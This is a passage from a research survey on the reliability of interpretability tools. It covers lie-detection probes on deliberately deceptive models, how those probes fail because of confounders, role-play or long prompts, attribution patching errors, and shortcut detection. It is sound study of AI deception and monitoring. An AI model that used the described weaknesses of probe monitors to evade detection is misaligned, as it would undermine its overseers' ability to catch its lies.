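Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied on every rival trial. At the final layer, probes fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. The same activations still encoded the true bit, since probes fitted to both kinds of trial with that bit as the label scored 1.000 in all three runs.

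The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels, because the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt also states the bit, so a probe might be reading a copy that the model retained. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas probes could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, although no model deceived reliably in this version.

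When two properties are aliased in a probe's training data, the probe may follow either one. In several models, the ally-only probe read the true bit correctly at earlier layers and inverted it only at later ones. In a Mistral model that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probe scored 0.969 at the final layer.

Refitting a probe for each new condition can also mislead. Jayabahu gave one Llama model 14 variants of the system prompt without changing its weights. A single probe, fitted on a reference prompt and then frozen, had AUROCs between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials across all the variants. Probes refitted for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on these trials. Without the frozen probe's results, the low scores might suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. On one variant, both kinds of probe were perfect on held-out ally trials,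 but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986.

Here tool transfer succeeded and method transfer failed, but the reverse can also happen. Jayabahu fitted a probe where the bit was stated and reused it where the model had to work out the bit. The reused probe's AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. Reporting both results is safer than choosing one in advance.

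### Is there a general truth direction?

Researchers have argued for several years about whether models represent truth in the same direction whatever the subject. If they do, a probe with varied enough training data should find that direction and work across subjects. If each subject has its own direction, a linear lie detector will keep failing on subjects missing from its training data.

In early tests, probes often transferred poorly to new datasets. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The probe was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained error-detecting probes on one dataset and tested them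 on another, using ten datasets in all. The probes beat chance on most pairs of datasets, but they rarely beat a simple method that used only the model's output logits. When they did, the two datasets usually called for similar skills, such as recalling facts.

Orgad and colleagues scored each probe by its AUROC or one minus its AUROC, whichever was larger, so a reversed probe counted as a success. This makes sense for testing whether two datasets share any information about truth, but a monitor that is reliably backwards would score as well as one that works.

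Liu and colleagues then trained probes on more than 40 datasets and tested them on types of task not in the training data. Accuracy rose to about 70%. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples from each. The researchers took these results as a hopeful sign that a universal truth direction exists.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion, that models probably have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled. The paper trained probes on seven datasets and found that the cosine similarity between their directions was below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better (a correlation of 0.59). Probes for general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, while those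 for biology and arithmetic were largely isolated. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh gave much worse results than training on the seventh itself, and no weighted sum of the other six directions did as well. However, a single probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the specialised ones.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain both sets of findings. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of true and false statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. They added two unusual kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the expectation-inverted set, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as a lie.

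Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own domain. Probes trained on one of the five ordinary domains also did well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two unusual ones. Transfer was even worse from the expectation-inverted set to ordinary statements, where the probe scored about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe.

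Some of the reversal behind the 0.28 comes from the labels, because that probe learned to flag true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that detected only literal truth would be backwards on the expectation-inverted set, so the joint probe must also respond to what the prompt leads the user to expect.

### What transfer can and can't show

Poor transfer does not show that two datasets have no truth direction in common. In the example above, let dataset A contain the ordinary questions, where truth and compliance agree, and dataset B the questions where they are opposed. True answers have the activation (1, 3) in A and (1, −3) in B, so a probe trained on A has weights (1, 3) and one trained on B has weights (1, −3). Each has an AUROC of 0 on the other's data. The cosine similarity of their directions is

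(1 · 1 + 3 · (−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −0.8

The first dimension encodes truth in the same way in both datasets, although comparing these probes might suggest otherwise. If we train on equal amounts of A and B, compliance no longer predicts the label, so the probe puts all its weight on the first dimension and classifies every example correctly. Ying and colleagues argue that, in earlier work too, a shared direction may exist even though training on one dataset doesn't find it.

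A joint probe's success is not conclusive evidence of a shared representation of truth either. Suppose the model encodes truth in the first dimension for biology and in the second for arithmetic, with nothing in common. A probe with weights (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, because it is the sum of the two separate probes. Azizian and colleagues found a hint of this in their data, where a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes.

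Testing a probe on a subject left out of training helps to distinguish a general direction from a sum of specialised ones, because only the general direction should work there. The evidence is mixed. Azizian and colleagues saw large drops in performance. Liu and colleagues achieved 70% accuracy on new kinds of task, which was better than the 65% or so from asking the model whether an answer was correct, but far from reliable. Ying and colleagues trained their joint probe on examples from every domain in which they tested it, so they did not test it on a new one.

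They looked for general and domain-specific directions separately. They fitted a joint probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another probe to what remained and repeated the process. The first direction they found was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the domain. After removing the shared directions, they could still fit accurate probes to single domains, but these probes performed near chance on other domains. Llama therefore seems to have both general and domain-specific directions, as well as some shared by only a few domains.

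The model may not use the general direction. In a smaller Llama, adding most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the preference for correct answers to factual questions, while adding the general one slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that helps detect lies but plays no part in producing answers.

They also found a better way to compare two probes:

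similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%; it gives equal weight to every dimension, including thousands in which the activations barely vary. This helps to explain why Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate relationship. The correlation is less useful as a warning, because computing it requires a probe for the new domain, and a monitor's developers often lack the labelled examples needed to train one.

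Training can also change the relationships between a model's directions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base model and 0.62 after it was trained as a chatbot. A finding about whether truth directions are shared may therefore not hold for another version of the same model.

### Lie detectors and role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues tested existing lie detectors on models playing characters who believe false things. Three models answered 1,486 questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. This produced 8,916 responses.

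Von Klinski and colleagues counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant would normally say, even if it fitted the character's beliefs. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because users see the same falsehood whatever the model's internal reason. One could argue that an actor speaking lines isn't lying, and that a probe which follows the character's beliefs is making no mistake.

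In the original responses, the system prompt gives the answer away, because every true answer comes with the assistant's prompt and every false one with a character's. The team therefore also placed both answers under the character's prompt, where the true answer is out of character and less likely. Three further tests each set truth against one property that a probe might have learned instead:

- Likelihood: the model sees a quiz in which false answers earn points, with many examples, until a false answer becomes more likely than a true one.
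- Persona belief: the prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves open whether the answer should agree with her.
- Compliance: the prompt requires square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a false one as "[11]", which follows it.

The eight earlier probes were all linear and differed mainly in their training data. The table gives AUROCs for five of them, and for a new one that the team designed, on Llama 3.3 70B:

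| Training data | Role-play, separate prompts | Role-play, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
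| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests on Llama, and all but one scored below chance on compliance. The exception was a probe made from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on persona belief. Training teaches models to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually also breaks a rule. The probes seem to have learned to detect the rule-breaking.

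Unfamiliar text cannot fully explain the drop in scores. The researchers tested this by placing both answers under the assistant's prompt. One answer was again foreign to the prompt, but this time the true answer was also the more likely and the more compliant one. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the characters' prompts.

The new probe is trained on the same kind of true and false statements as the probe in the table's first row, plus questions that the model is instructed to answer wrongly. For "Does oxygen have the symbol O?", the model is told to say "No", but "Yes" is still labelled "honest". These questions break the link between truth and compliance in the training data, as combining datasets A and B did in the example. They seem to account for most of the improvement over the first-row probe, since adding them without any new subject matter gave nearly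 the same scores as the new probe.

The new probe's perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising because the team designed its training data to remove those confounders. The role-play results are more informative. The probe's average AUROC was at least 0.900 on each of the three models, but it was weaker on some fictional characters. For a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored only 0.693 on Gemma 3 when both answers had the same prompt.

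A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test and 1.000 on role-play with separate prompts, but only 0.171 on role-play with the same prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounders to find. Their experiments also covered only single replies, but a chatbot may drift into a character over a long conversation.

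An unidentified confounder seems hard to remove. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained deception probes for a small Llama model on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. It then looked for a subset of the activations' principal components that would transfer. Ranking the components by the training data did not identify the right subset, nor did ranking them by the new data.

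### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

SAEs might help with this problem. If one latent represented truth and another represented compliance, a probe could use only the first, and a person could check which it had used. In 2025, two groups tested whether probes built on SAE latents perform better on new data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods in several difficult settings, including a shift between training and test data. SAE probes beat the simpler methods on some individual datasets, but logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average in every setting. Adding SAE probes to a combination of simpler methods didn't consistently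 improve results. The researchers could also spot spurious correlations and poor-quality data about as well without SAEs, which had at first looked promising for this.

The example with truth and compliance suggests one reason. If the two properties always occur together in the training data, a latent for compliance separates the answers as well as a latent for truth, so we still can't tell from the training labels which to use. A person could choose between them, but only if the SAE has a suitable latent for each and the latents are described correctly. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs missed most rare features in artificial data, so an SAE may not always have both latents.

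These results do not rule out better SAEs. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* argues that researchers should judge SAEs by measurable improvement on useful tasks, but accepts that more ambitious versions may be worth pursuing. One objection to the experiments is that they mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, even a perfect SAE would not have helped.

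### A short signal in a long prompt

A probe without any confounder can still fail when prompts get longer. Most probes give every token a score and then have to combine the scores into one. Suppose a harmful request takes up 10 tokens that score 8 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. In a 20-token prompt the average is

(10 · 8 − 10 · 1) / 20 = 3.5

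and the probe raises an alarm. If the same request appears in a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the average is

(10 · 8 − 99,990 · 1) / 100,000 ≈ −1.0

and it does not. The probe scored the harmful tokens just as highly, but the harmless ones outweighed them.

Taking the highest score instead gives 8 in both cases. But a longer prompt has more chances to cause a false alarm. If one in every 100,000 harmless tokens scores above the threshold, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token prompts will cause a false alarm, but nearly all harmless 900,000-token prompts will.

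Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They wanted to train on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much. The probe they selected is a compromise between averaging and taking the maximum. It computes a weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and then takes the highest:

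score = maximum over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j running over the 10 tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. A single odd token has less influence because its neighbours usually pull the average down, while a harmful passage of several words still stands out. (The actual probe adds up the results from 10 such sets of scores and weights.)

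The table shows how several probes did. "Long" prompts contain large amounts of computer code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines scores | Harmful short prompts missed | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
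| Weighted average in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Weighted average, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The weighted-average probe missed about a tenth of harmful short prompts and almost nine in ten harmful long ones. Because it raised no false alarms on long prompts, its developers could have thought it was working well on them. Taking the maximum instead fixed the missed detections but would have flagged nearly half of all harmless long prompts.

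The 10-token method solved most of the length problem without any long training prompts, but some other kinds of shift still caused errors. The selected probe missed 26% of conversations in which the harmful purpose emerged over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. No single design was best on every test set. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend combining a suitable design with varied training data.

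They also had the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

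## When do attribution scores go wrong without warning?

Attribution scores go wrong without warning when they depend on an approximation that holds for one component or architecture but fails for another. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching, the method it approximates, on the IOI task. The correlation between the two was 0.979 for the attention outputs of GPT-2 small but only 0.006 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large. Attribution patching returns a full list of scores in both cases, and nothing in the second list shows that it is useless.

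### When the slope is flat

Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope at its current value, so the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same all the way to the new value. Attention weights often break this condition.

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is higher by g. The softmax gives "Mary" the weight

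w = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

and the slope of this weight is

dw/dg = w(1 − w)

With a gap of 6, the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is 0.0025. Now we patch in activations from another sentence that reverse the gap, so that g goes from 6 to −6. Attribution patching predicts a change of

−12 · 0.0025 ≈ −0.03

but the weight actually falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a change of −0.995. The head has switched from one name to the other, and the estimate is more than 30 times too small.

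Attribution scores can be falsely low when an attention weight is saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum that small changes hardly move it, while a large change can reverse it. The resulting score looks the same as that of a component that does nothing. Falsely high scores do less damage because researchers can patch the top-scoring components exactly and discard those that don't matter, whereas they never test the ones near the bottom.

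In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for such false negatives in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Patching every activation exactly is impractical at scale, since a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. In the largest Pythia model, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in, many queries and keys had large true effects but low estimated ranks. Replacing many of these changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation caused the low estimates.

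Their repair is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use a gradient only from there on:

estimated effect = (new weights − old weights) · gradient with respect to the weights

In the example, the first factor is now −0.995 instead of −0.03. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

### When two paths cancel

Kramár and colleagues found another source of false negatives. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 5 − 4.95 = 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

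To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the gradient calculation once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. They then add up the sizes of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Say the network has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 5, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other nine gives 0.05. The result is 5.45 / 10 = 0.545, which is high enough for someone to check the component. (That it lands so near the true 0.5 is luck.)

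The evidence that cancellation caused the real misses is decent but incomplete. The repair raised the scores of three badly underrated neurons in particular. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause, it must have occurred between two indirect paths. The repair helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because two paths that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on the next.

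AtP*, the version with both repairs, found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives tested, but it can still miss some.

### Better slopes

In the attention example, integrated gradients would have given the right answer. The slope averaged over ten evenly spaced points is 0.083, and multiplying that by −12 gives −0.995. But Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that applying the method to each head separately takes about 25 GPU-days of compute per task in a model with 8 billion parameters.

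Relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the gradient by modified rules, costs no more than attribution patching. One of the rules treats the number by which layer normalisation divides its inputs as fixed. The table gives correlations with activation patching on 100 IOI prompts:

| Model | Residual stream, attribution patching | Residual stream, RelP | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP |
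|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP is better in every row, but nobody would have expected its score of 0.622 for MLP outputs in Qwen2 7B from its near-perfect score in GPT-2. The gains for attention outputs were smaller, and plain attribution patching did slightly better in GPT-2 small. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder latents in a small Pythia model, and these were about as faithful as circuits found with ten-step integrated gradients. But the two methods are not interchangeable. Li and Subramani found little overlap between the circuits that RelP and EAP-IG, a version of integrated gradients, produced for the same task.

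Zhang and Wang tried to predict which estimates will be wrong. The error of attribution patching is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change in the activation and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the slope itself changes. Their reliability score is the size of the first term divided by the size of the estimate. In the attention example the first term is about −0.18 and the estimate −0.03, so the score is about 6. Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting anything above 0.3.

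Adding the first term to the estimate also helps, though sometimes not enough. Here it gives −0.21, still far from −0.995. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each gives −0.991. Five steps also worked better than one in real models. For the five most important components on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average error fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with one step and to 3.0% with five, compared with 3.3% for integrated gradients. In Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

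Attribution patching understated the effect of head 4.11 in GPT-2 small by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head belongs to the published IOI circuit and ranks 7th by exact patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, so Zhang and Wang's method would have caught the error. The correction moved the head up to 12th.

The score flags most large errors but also raises many false alarms. In Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. It can also miss an error completely. A ReLU unit that is switched off has zero slope and zero curvature, so neither the estimate nor the score reflects what would happen if a patch switched the unit on.

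A more direct check is to patch the components that the method ranked low. Kramár and colleagues patch many random sets of these components, one set at a time. For each component, they compare the runs in which it was patched with the runs in which it was not. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. The test assumes that the effects of separate components roughly add up, which is doubtful where backup heads compensate for one another.

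### Scores that should add up

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the network's output as an amount of "relevance" and passes it back layer by layer to the input. Its main principle is conservation, which requires the scores in every layer to add up to the output. If the output is 7, the scores of the words in the input sentence add up to 7.

Gradient × input, a simple attribution method, conserves relevance in a linear network, meaning that its scores add up to the output. For f = 3x₁ + 2x₂ with inputs 1 and 2, the scores are 3 and 4, and the output is 7. Conservation fails when the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For f = x₁x₂ with inputs 2 and 3, each input gets a score of 6, so the scores total 12 but the output is 6.

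*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proved that two parts of a transformer break conservation. One is the attention head, which copies information from a token's vector and also uses that vector to help determine how much attention the token gets. The head multiplies the two, which adds an extra term to the total, so some heads count for too much and others for too little.

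Layer normalisation is worse. The total of these scores measures how the output responds when every input grows by the same proportion. Normalisation divides by the spread of its inputs, so doubling all of them changes almost nothing, and the total is close to zero:

relevance before the layer = [1 − Var / (ε + Var)] · relevance after it

Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If Var is 1 and ε is 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 of the total score is passed on. The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative ones cancel in the total, so the user sees a normal-looking pattern of highlighted words.

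Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention weights and the normalisation divisor as constants in the backward pass. To test the resulting scores, they started with a blank sentence, added its words back in order of score and measured the average probability of the correct class. Their change raised this average from 0.847 to 0.908 on film reviews, where a random order gave 0.664, and from 0.652 to 0.750 on emotions in tweets. Most of the gain came from treating the normalisation divisor as a constant.

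But broken conservation doesn't always ruin the ranking. On a graph version of the MNIST digits, the unrepaired totals were almost anticorrelated with the network's output, yet the repair raised the test score only from 0.942 to 0.948.

The attention rule treats attention weights as fixed, so no relevance flows back through the queries, a limitation Ali and colleagues acknowledge. On IOI, the S-Inhibition Heads work by changing the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so the rule would assign the S-Inhibition Heads no relevance for this effect.

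### New rules for Mamba

Mamba is an alternative to the transformer that has no attention heads. It reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running state:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is the current input, h_t the state and y_t the output. The matrices A, B and C depend on the current input, which lets the model keep some information and discard the rest. The input therefore again affects the output in two ways, as x_t and through the matrices, and the transformer rules don't handle this.

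In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found that conservation broke in this running state and in two other places. One is the SiLU activation function, which multiplies its input by a number that depends on the same input. The other is a gate that multiplies two signals and doubles the relevance, as in the x₁x₂ example. They treat A, B, C and the SiLU's multiplier as constants. They also treat half of the gate's product as constant, which cancels the doubling.

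The explanations were tested by deleting inputs in two orders, lowest-scoring first and highest-scoring first. If the scores are good, the output should fall slowly in the first case and quickly in the second. The table gives the area between the two output curves, so higher is better and a random order scores about zero. The language model has 2.8 billion parameters, and the image tests used a vision model built on the same design.

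| Method | Film reviews | Medical biographies | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| LRP with the earlier rule for normalisation | 0.820 | 5.305 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

The third row shows the failure that comes without warning. On Mamba, the older rules beat the usual gradient methods every time, so comparing only those methods would not have revealed a problem. It took a comparison with the new rules to see how much the older ones missed.

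Leaving out the rule for the running state hurt the score on images most, reducing it from 4.715 to 0.144. Leaving out the gate rule reduced it only to 4.022, and leaving out the SiLU rule only to 4.618. The older rules scored far higher than 0.144, so a partial repair can apparently be worse than none, although the partial repair and the older rules also treat convolution layers differently.

One check is to add up the scores and compare the total with the output. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did this for many examples and found that the totals for gradient × input were far from the output. MambaLRP came much closer, and the remaining gap was due to constant terms in the network that belong to no input. A correct total doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are right. Integrated gradients conserves relevance by design, but it did worse on Mamba than the older rules.

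### Shortcuts that nobody mentioned

People often use attribution to find out whether a model has learned a shortcut, such as recognising a disease by the hospital's label on the X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this works by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, so that the model could recognise the class from that feature alone.

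To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the shortcut's class. In the comparison models, fewer than 10% switched.

When the researchers knew about the tag and ran attribution on images that contained it, the maps did highlight it. The trouble is that they also highlighted it for models that ignored it. The table shows how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical:

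| Method | Hands, model relies on tag | Hands, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog images, the gradient maps matched the ideal slightly better for the model that did not use the tag. An auditor with one model and one map could not have told whether that model used the tag. Guided Backpropagation scored highest for models that rely on the tag, but it also traces objects for networks with random weights, so its high scores here may have little to do with the model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

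Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as images with a tag, and the method measures how much the model's prediction depends on that concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur, and it did not flag models that ignored these features. However, it can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether the maps would alert a user who doesn't know about the shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. They compared maps from models with and without the shortcut on images without the tag, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their numbers are less clear, because the similarity for hands was 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation but only 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods, which is weak by their own guideline. However, noisy maps from any two networks would differ,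 and a user could not tell from a difference that a tag is to blame. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts, but it also relies on comparing models with and without the shortcut, and an auditor rarely has both.

The better evidence comes from people. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that there might be a shortcut. The medians for the classifier that relied on one were:

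| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept activation explanations rejected the faulty model. The others who saw explanations were somewhat more doubtful than those who saw none, but their median rating of 3 was not a rejection. Some of the doubt was probably general wariness, since participants who saw the influential training images without a warning also gave the sound model a 3.

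Adding the suspected signal to clean images and counting how many predictions change, which is the researchers' own test for a learned shortcut, would have exposed the fault without any attribution. This test also requires the auditor to know which signal to suspect, but an auditor who routinely crops images, blurs backgrounds and covers corners could find a shortcut without having guessed exactly what it was.

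### What no score of this kind can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method is complete and linear, using its scores to infer how a model behaves can be no better than guessing at random. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages each feature's contribution over many combinations of the others. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

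A model with one input shows how this can happen. Take the baseline 0, the actual input 1, and two possible models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 5x − 4x²

Both f and g give 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. Suppose x is an applicant's income and a bank uses the output to decide on a loan. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.66. The applicant needs to know which model the bank uses, but the score is the same for both. With several inputs, a complete method can divide the total among them in different ways, though linearity restricts how.

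The theorem shows that such methods can fail, but not that they fail on every network. Restricting the class of models might rule out cases like g. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the properties, though lacking one doesn't make a method reliable. The plain gradient, which is not complete, answers the applicant's question correctly for small changes, giving a slope of 1 for f and −3 for g. But it failed in the attention example, where the question was what happens when a patch replaces one value with a distant one. Integrated gradients answered that question correctly because it is complete.

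Bilodeau and colleagues therefore advise researchers to define the question first. Running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can then outperform complex attribution methods. Two runs are enough for the loan. For the components of a language model, repeated runs amount to exact activation patching, which is practical for a short list of heads but not for billions of neuron activations.

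## Do methods built for transformers work on other architectures?

Many methods built for transformers also work on other architectures, provided the network has what they rely on. Researchers have steered and probed models that have no attention heads, and traced circuits in models that generate many tokens at once. But overlooking one detail can make a working method appear to fail. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) applied the logit lens, a tool for reading predictions from a network's middle layers, to a small model called MDLM. The lens's predictions matched the model's final text at most 8% of the time. When they included a rescaling step that the model applies before its output, the figure rose to 87%.

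### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Where that is missing or different |
|---|---|---|
| Probing and steering | Activations to read or change | Present in every network, but some models also require a choice of when to do it |
| Logit lens | Layers that add to a residual stream which the output layer can read | Networks that normalise after each addition, as the original transformer of 2017 did |
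| Circuits of attention heads | Attention heads | Mamba and convolutional networks |
| Logit difference | One next token to score | Diffusion language models |
| Patching a single component | Other components that stay in use after the patch | Mixture-of-experts models |

Some attribution methods need a rule for each type of layer, so Mamba needed new ones, which MambaLRP introduced. The idea of a circuit depends less on the architecture. As Barez and colleagues point out, research on circuits began with convolutional image networks, which have no attention heads.

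Mamba and RWKV are recurrent models. They carry information forward in a fixed-size state that they update at each token, rather than attending to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Each Mamba layer moves information between tokens through a convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and a state-space block, which updates the state. In RWKV, one half of each layer carries the state forward using a simplified form of attention, and the other half resembles an MLP. Both models add every layer's output to a residual stream, as transformers do.

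Diffusion language models usually contain a transformer but use it differently. They start with a sequence of blanks or random tokens, predict all positions at once, keep some predictions and redo the rest. Attention runs in both directions, so a later word can influence an earlier one.

### Steering and probing without attention

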